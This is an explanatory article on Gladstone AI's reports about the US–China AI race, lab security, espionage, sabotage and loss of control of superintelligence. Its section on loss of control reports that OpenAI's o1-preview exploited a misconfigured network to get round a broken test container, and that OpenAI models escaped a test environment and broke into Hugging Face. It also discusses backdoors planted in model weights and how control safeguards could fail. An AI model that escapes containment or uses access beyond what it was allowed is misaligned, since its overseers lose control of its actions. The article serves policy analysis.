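# Gladstone AI on the US–China AI race: national security and loss of control

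## What is Gladstone AI, and how did China become central to its work?

Gladstone AI is a small American consultancy that advises the US government on the security risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its founders are the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who came from the start-up world, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who left the firm in early 2024. Gladstone is best known for two documents. In March 2024 it published a plan, written for the State Department, for regulating the most powerful AI systems and banning companies from training systems above a certain level. In April 2025 it published a study of how the United States could build such a system without China stealing or sabotaging it.

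The first document's executive summary does not mention China, but the second's mentions the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in its opening paragraph.

### The firm and its clients

Jeremie Harris trained as a physicist. His first company was SharpestMinds, a marketplace for mentoring in AI, according to Penguin Random House's author biography *Jeremie Harris*. Beall had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*.

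The brothers began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. Their early audiences mostly agreed that the risks were serious but said another department was responsible, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, a March 2024 news report. Late that year they found an office that was responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to that list. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai*, a page of federal registration data, gives the company's founding date as 23 August 2022, after the brothers had begun their briefings.

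Gladstone is a for-profit company, and its visible income comes from government contracts. HigherGov lists its main line of business as computer training. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, a third-party tally, lists about $1.3 million in three federal awards, all from the Air Force, but omits the State Department's $250,000. Over half of the $1.3 million comes from a June 2025 contract to apply AI to flight testing. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* lists a $5 million ceiling for that contract, with $720,000 committed so far and Gladstone as the only bidder.

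In VentureBeat's 2024 article *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Jeremie Harris said that the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in its findings. A company that sells advice on AI risk gains when officials worry about it, but the sums on record are small, and the largest contract has little to do with catastrophe. Beall left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, which launched on the day the 2024 plan came out. Harris said that the group was independent and that Gladstone had no part in the timing.

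### Some terms

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To train a model, a lab runs vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Gladstone worries so much about theft because anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without paying for the enormously expensive training.

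Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and it depends on how many advanced chips a developer has and for how long. Export controls are government limits on selling those chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries. A government can restrict chips more easily than ideas or code because chips are physical objects.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. It does not exist yet, though the leading labs are trying to build it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which Gladstone defines as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. This can happen without malice if training gives a capable system slightly wrong goals.

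### The 2024 Action Plan

The two brothers and Beall wrote the plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drawing on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the frontier labs. The full document is 247 pages long. Its first page states that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, which headlines about a "government report" tended to omit.

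The 2024 plan is about two dangers: weaponisation, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control. According to the plan, both get worse because the labs are racing one another. The first company to reach AGI may take most of the profits, so each has a strong reason to spend on capability and a weak one to spend on safety or security. The race at the centre of the plan is therefore a commercial one between American companies. The executive summary describes foreign states as possible thieves of American models and as countries that might later start an "AGI arms race".

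Harris and colleagues lay out their remedies as a sequence:

- In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on AI developers, set up an observatory to track the field, and tighten controls on the supply of chips.
- The time gained would go to training officials, planning for emergencies and funding technical safety research.
- Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license the training and release of powerful models, backed by civil and criminal liability.
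- Finally, the United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to verify that countries complied and a regime among allies to control the chip supply chain.

The most drastic proposal was a legal ceiling on compute. A developer would need a licence to train above one threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal. The regulator could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Harris and colleagues set the thresholds using a "breakout timeline", the time an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the current best. Their worked example aims for a timeline of 18 months to reach a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, under worst-case assumptions.

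The report also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations, and explore tying chip export licences to on-chip technology that could reveal large training runs. According to TIME, the report conceded that heavy regulation might strengthen foreign chip industries, and that better algorithms might one day let people train dangerous systems with so little compute that no compute limit would cover them.

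Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban without some outside shock. Others criticized the evidence. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), a news article, describes a split between those who dismissed the plan as unscientific and those who liked its concrete suggestions.

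The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shared Gladstone's fears. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he liked the plan's tiered structure but thought its compute thresholds were far too low. In the plan's example, lighter rules start at 10²³ operations of training compute, strict ones at 10²⁴, and the prohibited tier at 10²⁵. An outside estimate put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the tier for models deemed too dangerous to develop would have included one already on public sale. Mowshowitz thought the lowest realistic threshold for a ban was 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. He expected the thresholds as written to seriously harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, though more to Britain and other friendly countries than to China.

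Gladstone answered in the comments that all the numbers were illustrations of how to calculate consistent thresholds, not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but added that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, so Gladstone should have picked ones it would actually choose. Both points seem fair. The executive summary does tell regulators to set their own thresholds, but a ceiling on compute is hard to evaluate without a number, since nearly all its benefits and drawbacks depend on how high it is.

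Mowshowitz's second complaint applies equally to Gladstone's later work. To show that labs lacked safeguards against loss of control, the plan quotes three of the roughly 200 people interviewed. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their lab was unprepared, but the plan does not give that figure.

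### From regulating AI to securing it

In the second document, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examine what it would take to run a national superintelligence project, meaning a government-backed effort to build, secure and control superintelligence. They spent twelve months on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders and experts on export controls. In November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel, who looked at it as an attacker would. The report's security findings rely heavily on that visit and on the interviews, most of them anonymous.

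The public version is redacted, and the blanks vary randomly in length so that nobody can guess the missing words from their size. Some redactions understandably cover the details of attacks, but others remove whole recommendations, including much of the passage on how the United States might delay Chinese progress. Outsiders can therefore judge the general argument but not all of the policy recommendations.

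Nobody has publicly identified a sponsor for the 2025 report, although some press accounts call it government-sponsored. The first page of the 2024 plan states that Gladstone prepared it for the State Department's review. The 2025 report opens with the brothers' names and a company email address, and its description of its scope mentions no client. Billy Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, names no sponsor either. The brothers told Perrigo that the unredacted report had circulated inside the Trump White House, which did not respond to his questions, but this does not show that the government commissioned it. Most likely Gladstone wrote the report on its own initiative and the "government-sponsored" label carried over from the 2024 plan, though public information does not rule out an undisclosed client.

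Perrigo also notes that the report does not argue for or against a national project. That is its formal position, and much of its advice is meant to apply even if no project starts. The tone is less neutral, since Harris and Harris call the right kind of project a "historic opportunity" and warn that the time to start one is running out.

The two documents differ most in the role they give the government. In the 2024 document it was an outside regulator that would license the labs' work. In 2025 it is a partner and supervisor, probably through the Department of Energy, and the chapters cover data centres, supply chains, personnel, counterintelligence and the chain of command. The 2025 document keeps the power to halt development but places it within the project. The international plans are also smaller. The 2024 document proposed a treaty and an agency to monitor it. In 2025 the brothers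 report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China seriously, and they put off any deal until tamper-proof chips can verify it.

The 2024 and 2025 documents both cover export controls and loss of control, which gets its own chapter in 2025. The alarm about China also grew partly out of the first project. Harris and Harris recount that lab insiders interviewed for the 2024 plan told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. If the insiders were right, a rule that slowed American labs without securing them would do little to keep dangerous models out of foreign hands.

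The debate in Washington was moving in the same direction. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Harris and Harris credit with bringing the idea of a government project into the mainstream. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and argued from the trend that superintelligence might arrive before 2030. He expected progress to speed up as AI took over more and more of AI research. He also predicted that a frightening demonstration or an accident would alarm the security agencies, and that the president would then consider options that sounded outlandish in 2024, up to nationalising the research.

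Five months later the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially recommended a version of this. The think tank MEI quotes its call for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president, urged "moonshot" programmes on the same model. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests. Harris and Harris cite it as proof that China is a serious competitor.

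The new administration had little interest in a licensing agency. Its July 2025 plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises, favours removing regulation and supports open-source AI, whereas Gladstone had wanted to consider criminal penalties for publishing the weights of powerful models. The plan still includes national security assessments, the part of Gladstone's agenda that matched the administration's priorities.

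The political turn probably affected the report's audience and emphasis more than the original idea. Twelve months before April 2025 was the spring of 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essay and well before the Commission's report or the election. The brothers also recall that, while they were still working on the first plan, a lab researcher took Jeremie aside on a tour and asked them to recommend nationalisation.

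Gladstone remains active. The Air Force placed a further $150,000 order under the flight-test contract in January 2026, and Jeremie Harris still comments publicly as chief executive. In an interview on 29 November 2026, he discussed a series of recent technology failures at American institutions and suggested that hurried patches for flaws found by AI might explain some of them (EconoTimes, *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Discovery as Attack Attribution Remains Difficult*). He declined to blame China or anyone else, saying that the evidence did not support confident attribution and that a state could plant clues pointing to another country.

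## Why does Gladstone want both a US lead and stronger control of AI?

The Harrises believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that controlling one may be impossible, and that the United States cannot currently trust China to keep a deal on AI. The concerns about control and about China usually come from opposing camps. The control problem alone would be a reason for everyone to slow down until researchers solve it, while distrust of China alone would be a reason for the United States to race. But a joint slowdown requires a partner that keeps its word, and a race may end with a machine that nobody controls. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris called the problem over-constrained, meaning that no available plan meets all its conditions.

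Edouard Harris said in the same interview that AI safety advocates and national-security officials were not listening to each other. In his account, the advocates play down the evidence that the Chinese government breaks agreements. The officials start from that evidence, conclude that the United States must win, and either ignore the control problem or hope engineers solve it along the way. Jeremie added that the two camps' claims are logically independent, so one person can believe both. The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that they interact in practice, since a reckless race makes loss of control more likely. Jeremie agreed that contradictions arise once you decide what to do.

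The claim about China could weaken, because Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. However, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

### The case for a lead

Lead time is how long the leading country would have before its rival reached the same AI capability. Harris and Harris argue that the United States needs a lot of it, whether the main worry is weaponisation or loss of control. A country that could control and deploy a superintelligence would have an advantage no rival could overcome, so coming second could be disastrous. A lead also gives researchers time to develop the tools they need to prevent loss of control. But if the United States gets very close to superintelligence before those tools exist, they argue, pushing on "could create more problems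 than it solves".

The third danger Gladstone describes is concentrated power. Gladstone argues that a Chinese superintelligence would in effect belong to Xi personally, whereas an American project could at least have public oversight. This seems the weakest of the three arguments, because Gladstone also writes that American checks and balances would fail against superintelligence. A US lead would therefore protect people from tyranny only if someone built new checks first.

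The resulting strategy has three parts. The United States would delay China's progress, using some of the most powerful tools its security agencies have, secure American labs against theft, and then push on towards controlled superintelligence. The brothers list delay first, but their firmest rule is that the labs must be secured before the push to superintelligence, because without security, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States.

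A country can widen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Edouard Harris pointed out in the interview that speeding up brings the dangerous system closer, which creates its own risks. He thinks the leader therefore has to move towards slowing its rival.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose American labs would reach superintelligence in month 24 and China, working alone, in month 42. The American lead would be 42 − 24 = 18 months.

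| Case | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No theft or sabotage | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| China steals the model | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 |
| China steals the model and sets US work back six months | Month 30 | Month 24 | −6 months |
| US research goes six months faster, no theft | Month 18 | Month 42 | 24 months |
| US research goes six months faster, China steals the model | Month 18 | Month 18 | 0 |
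| US delays China by six months, no theft | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

In the extreme case, theft cuts the US lead to zero, however fast the Americans work. The lead would shrink less if the thief lacked enough chips to run and improve the model. Faster US research and delaying China both produce a 24-month lead, but faster research also makes superintelligence arrive six months sooner.

A US lead improves safety only if the United States uses the extra time to work on controlling AI. Suppose that controlling a system takes 12 months of work on a nearly finished version. With an 18-month lead, the United States could pause development for those 12 months and still finish six months ahead. If it spends the 18 months building a stronger system instead, it will have done none of the control work.

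### How likely is loss of control?

Harris and Harris talked to 12 current or former frontier-lab researchers about the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Typical estimates of the chance of this happening, once someone builds one, ran from 10% to 80%. Estimates below 10% were unusual, and many researchers had raised theirs over the previous year. The brothers noticed no difference between the estimates of people with and without a financial stake in the labs. They take this as evidence against the theory that insiders exaggerate the danger to win regulation that favours their companies.

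Twelve people are too few for that comparison to mean much, and the brothers do not explain how they chose them. The sample is probably skewed, since people who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) tend to have chosen the field because they thought the problem was serious. The range is also wide, and a 10% risk might justify very different policies from an 80% risk. Still, even 10% is enormous for a danger this large. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

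The labs' plans, as insiders described them, help explain the worry. The plan for capability is fairly simple: build AI agents that can do AI research, use them to build better agents, and repeat. To keep these agents under control, developers must first improve the tools for reading a model's internal workings enough to reveal deception. They must then remove the dangerous tendencies rather than merely hide them. Finally, the same methods must keep working on each new generation, at levels of capability where nobody has tried them. Harris and Harris think the first two steps need major breakthroughs. They still say they are optimistic that a national project could solve control well enough for its purposes, but offer little support for this beyond the talent of the people working on it.

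Some of the evidence comes from models' behaviour. In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's o1-preview had to recover a piece of text from a software container, an isolated environment for running programs, but the container would not start. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found an access point that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. In a more serious case that OpenAI revealed in 2026, its models escaped an isolated test environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts developers' code, according to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026).

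These cases fall well short of a superintelligence that nobody can stop. But Harris and Harris predicted in 2025 that containment failures would get worse, and the 2026 breakout reached another organisation's systems.

Gladstone also argues that control of AI depends on security. A former Mossad cyber operative told Gladstone that the worst outcome would be an American "AI superweapon" with a Chinese or Russian backdoor hidden in its weights. A spy with access to the training data could plant one, and the project might look like a success until someone used the backdoor.

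### The proposed safeguards

Many of the safeguards are meant to get bad news to people who can act on it. Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve major decisions, such as whether to start a training run likely to produce dangerous capabilities. A full-time official with deep technical expertise would assess control risks, hold some authority over the whole project and report directly to its leadership. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. The oversight team would talk to them directly, because insiders told the brothers that some labs use their policy teams to filter what the government hears.

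The project would also need to be able to halt. Harris and Harris name three triggers: signs of a serious security breach, technical evidence that control will be too difficult under current conditions, and signs that oversight may fail. They do not say how much evidence would be enough. The compute ceiling in the 2024 plan had the same problem, but it matters more here because the people applying the rule would also be competing in the race.

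The brothers consulted nuclear weapons specialists about who may use a working system. They learned that launch authority does not always start with the president, and that commanders sometimes hold delegated powers with extra checks. A superintelligence project could likewise let cyber operators make some urgent, narrow decisions and send larger ones up to leaders who answer to voters. The comparison is limited because a nuclear operator chooses roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while an AI model accepts almost any instruction a person can write. The project would therefore need some way to validate instructions, and no staff member could use a highly persuasive model alone. Harris and Harris leave open how many people should approve a major decision and which decisions count as major.

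Under Gladstone's last safeguard, the project would favour the narrowest tools that could give the United States a lasting advantage, until researchers are confident they can control a general superintelligence. A system that only finds flaws in software, for example, should be easier to contain than one that can do everything. This is probably the most important proposal, because it offers a way to stay ahead without building a system nobody can control. It is also among the hardest to judge, since the public version leaves out what the tools would do.

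### Would a racing country stop?

Harris and Harris expect strong pressure to continue. They warn that leaders will be tempted to apply superficial fixes, and many of the lab insiders they interviewed doubted that their own bosses would act on signs of deception. Their view got some support in 2026, when the Speaker of the House warned, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead, according to AFP.

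The best reply is that a lead makes it easier to stop. In the illustration, a country 18 months ahead can halt for 12 months and still be ahead. But its leaders have to know how far ahead they are, and Jeremie Harris described the US ability to monitor Chinese AI as "really terrible". If the estimate could be wrong by a year in either direction, only six months of the lead are certain, and a cautious president might refuse a 12-month halt that would in fact have kept the country ahead.

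This is a good reason to gather more intelligence on Chinese AI, as the brothers urge. They write that better intelligence might let the United States decide not to build superintelligence at all if control looks unlikely, an option it lacks today.

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, has since proposed a strategy that also aims to keep options open. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 473*, lists its four parts as safety research, better visibility into AI projects at home and abroad, technology to verify agreements, and plans for emergencies. None of these is a campaign to delay China, so it is possible to share much of Gladstone's thinking about uncertainty without taking its most aggressive step.

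### What would the winner win?

Harris and Harris write that superintelligence would give a decisive and possibly permanent advantage to whoever builds and controls it first. In the podcast interview, Edouard Harris doubted that it would give its owner much advantage under current conditions, because something so much smarter than its owner would "do its own thing". Jeremie Harris then called it the decisive source of strategic advantage, but added that nobody could assume they would control it.

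The two statements are consistent if the advantage depends on control, and the 2025 report mostly includes that condition. Building superintelligence first would be a huge advantage if control works, but a disaster for everyone, including the winner, if it fails. The higher the chance of failure, the weaker the reason to build it first. The US would still have a reason to stop China from building it, because a Chinese system that escaped control would threaten Americans too. At the 80% end of the brothers' range, their own argument seems to favour delaying China and not building superintelligence, rather than racing to build it first.

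AI below the level of superintelligence may be the exception. Edouard Harris thought people might keep some "slippery control" over a roughly human-level system and point it in a particular direction. If such systems, or the narrow tools described above, gave a large advantage by themselves, a country could gain that advantage and stop before building superintelligence.

### Sabotage and deterrence

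Harris and Harris accept that delaying China risks escalation. They also warn that planting backdoors in Chinese models might be necessary but could trigger the loss of control they fear. They argue that the present course is dangerous anyway, because anyone who builds what looks like a superweapon will provoke a response. That is true, but sabotage could increase the danger, and the public version of their report does not estimate by how much.

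Other security analysts now discuss this openly. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has considered what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but also wants the US to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. Those preparations could make retaliation more likely, because if China knew that strikes were an option, it might read a cyberattack as the start of a larger attack.

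The best-known theory of AI sabotage comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether it obeys the rival or escapes control, so each state will disable any project that gets too close to building one. A state can start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those fail, to strikes on data centres. They argue that because every state expects this, none will rush to achieve dominance, and the stalemate will give them all more time.

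Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both sides to remain vulnerable, and suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres. They argue that a US Manhattan Project would be easy to see from space and would invite attack. Harris and Harris want well-defended data centres and a growing American lead. Under the MAIM theory, that combination would provoke China to strike.

Edouard Harris praised MAIM as the first work to highlight the need to actively interfere with rivals' AI projects. His criticism, which came from his intelligence contacts, was that the theory needs security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for states to breach. States train and equip proxy groups, so the gap between terrorist and state capabilities is small, and nobody can reliably set security at a level that stops only terrorists.

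One of the 2025 report's own footnotes gives an argument for MAIM, credited to Hendrycks, that model weights are easier to secure in a stalemate than in a race. In a race, a country that loses its data centre must either fall behind or move its work to a less secure site, where the weights could be stolen. If both countries are only trying to stop each other, a country that loses its data centre can lock the weights away and wait.

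Both approaches depend on each side seeing what the other is doing. Edouard Harris said that stability between major powers depends on the threat of retaliation, and that good security helps because it forces attackers to use methods large enough to detect. But sabotage works best when the victim cannot detect it. If American intelligence on Chinese AI is as poor as his brother says, the United States may not know when to make a threat or which project to threaten.

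### Was the urgency justified?

In April 2025 Harris and Harris reported that frontier researchers thought AI agents would be able to automate most current software engineering work within a year. The brothers found this belief sincere and well-founded, and concluded that the United States might have to start building a secure data centre within months.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers the best public check on the forecast. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the best model's horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Completing half of such tasks falls short of automating most of a profession, so the forecast was probably somewhat early, but it was right about the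 direction. Cotra notes that the record had been about five hours only two months before. METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling every four months, and its November 2026 update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

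Progress is less clear where computers cannot check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, although the newest models came close. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the projected horizons for 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

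For superintelligence, the important question is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the public conclusion is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress to superintelligence will follow, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

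A general speed-up would also shorten the lead. If research in both countries went twice as fast, China would catch up in nine months instead of 18, and the 12 months of control work in the illustration would no longer fit in that time unless AI sped up that work too.

The brothers' urgency about building data centres has held up better than their software forecast. Jeremie Harris said a data centre takes about 18 months to build, so one begun at the end of 2026 would open in mid-2028. In Mowshowitz's simple extrapolation, AI research runs without people before the end of 2027, which is before that data centre would open.

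## How strong is the evidence on espionage, sabotage and chip controls?

Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its AI labs. They fear that when an American lab gets close to superintelligence, China will steal what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotage the lab, and have Chinese companies finish development. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought this was the most likely result of current trends.

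The claim combines three threats:

- China could steal a model's weights and spend its own budget on improving the model.
- Research ideas could leak. Lab researchers told the brothers that a single insight can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. In the report's hypothetical example, a $10 billion model would then cost $1 billion.
- Someone could damage a data centre. The attacker gains no technology this way, but the victim may lose months.

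### What Gladstone found

The most quoted finding is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Harris and Harris also advise the government to assume that China knows all of the labs' current algorithmic secrets.

Gladstone's most specific finding is about sabotage. At the data centre the brothers toured, a former special forces operator estimated that destroying one key component would cost under $20,000, while the brothers put it at $20,000–30,000. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The facility cost about $2 billion, and the brothers say a few hundred thousand dollars of protection would fix the weakness.

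Many data-centre parts, such as transformers, generators and backup power supplies, come largely from China, and some come only from there. China could tamper with these parts or delay deliveries. ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power even when the server is off. These chips have deep access to the server, so a compromised one could do serious harm. TSMC, also Taiwanese, makes most AI chips. In early 2025 it did almost all of its packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory, in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion could hold up even chips made at its Arizona plant.

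### RAND's security levels

To describe how much protection a lab needs, Harris and Harris use a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. The top three levels matter here:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Operations to which those agencies give top priority |

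Superintelligence would almost certainly need Level 5. An expert who often works with the labs told the brothers that the next generation of models might already need Level 4, and that reaching it would take 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". A lab that started in April 2025, when the report came out, would therefore finish between October 2026 and April 2027. Level 5 would probably require new buildings, because teams studying the question have tentatively concluded that existing data centres can't be upgraded to it.

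RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights. A data centre could meet Level 5 and still be cheap to disable.

### Grading the evidence

| Finding | What it rests on | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China spies on US AI companies | A conviction and public disclosures | Strong |
| US data centres depend on Chinese parts | Industry interviews and public market data | Strong on dependence, weak on actual tampering |
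| A cheap attack could disable a $2 billion site for months | Direct inspection of one site, with the details redacted | Good for that site, uncertain for others |
| China has penetrated every frontier lab | Unnamed former officials and lab staff | Plausible but unproven |
| States regularly steal model weights | Unnamed lab insiders | Weak, with no named case |
| Level 4 takes 1.5 to 2 years | One unnamed expert | A rough guess |

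The sabotage finding is the best of Gladstone's original evidence. People who had carried out sabotage operations looked at a real site, and the person responsible for its security estimated the damage. But outsiders cannot check the redacted details, and one data centre is weak evidence about the rest. The brothers also told Perrigo about two past attacks on American AI data centres. In one, the attackers stole intellectual property. The other would have shut a facility for months if it had worked. Both accounts are second-hand, and the companies are unnamed.

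The main source for the claim about penetration is a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. A former OpenAI researcher also said that two security flaws, left unfixed for months, would together have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them unnoticed. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated". If the researcher is right, theft was possible, but his account doesn't show that anyone stole the weights. It is reasonable to infer that a capable spy service has got into at least some poorly defended companies, but the public evidence doesn't support the claim that it has "almost certainly" got into all of them.

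Later publications can make the evidence look broader than it is. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal weights, but his footnote cites Gladstone. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, also relies on Gladstone's findings, which he credits to "extraordinary inside access". Greg Allen, the think-tank analyst who doubted the 2024 plan's prospects, gave Perrigo a more independent argument, that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

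### What the public record shows

The clearest espionage case is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Mahmood. Ding took more than two thousand pages in 2022 and 2023, including material on how Google runs its AI data centres. He took documents rather than model weights, so the case supports Gladstone's worry about leaked ideas more than its claim about stolen models.

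Hackers have also targeted US technology companies. OpenAI reported that a Chinese group had sent its employees deceptive emails, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. Neither Gladstone nor Mahmood names a case in which a state stole a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

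Chinese companies have also allegedly copied American models without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs had over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI have made similar accusations. All four compete with the companies they accuse, but they can see the traffic on their own systems, so their numbers are probably more reliable than their claims about how much the copying helped. Better-guarded data centres would not stop distillation, because the copier uses the model as a customer would.

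Estimates put the American lead at about half a year. Mahmood cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that the US was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". A six-month lead would be too short for the 12 months of control work in the earlier illustration.

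Mahmood argues that such a steady gap points to distillation, because independent research would produce a less regular pattern. That conclusion seems premature, since companies that learned from published research and had fewer chips might also stay a steady few months behind.

The gap is evidence against the most literal reading of Gladstone's claim. If China routinely stole the best weights and gave them to its companies, the US lead should be close to zero, and those companies would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts. Chinese intelligence might be keeping stolen models for itself, or have stolen only older ones. But the simplest reading is that the United States has a lead and China could erase much of it with one successful theft.

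Outsiders can't easily judge how much lab security has improved since April 2025. Gladstone's sources saw some progress in the year before that, but not enough to stop a state attacker. Congress has since told the Pentagon to write security standards for AI. Mahmood (2026) points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the standards have no deadline for implementation and apply only to direct military contractors.

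### Vetting the researchers

Vetting matters most for preventing leaks of ideas, because a lab can limit who can copy its model weights, but researchers need to know the ideas to do their jobs. A senior researcher at one lab told the brothers that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. Mahmood cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China.

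According to Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence pressures people through their relatives and property in China. The pressure may begin with limits on a relative's healthcare or career and end with imprisonment. Former officials told them that Chinese intelligence targets people of Chinese ethnicity, including some US citizens. Some of the supporting detail is weakly sourced. In one story, Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they could not make a compulsory check-in. A dormitory assistant reported this to counterintelligence staff, and Gladstone later heard it from an unnamed former official.

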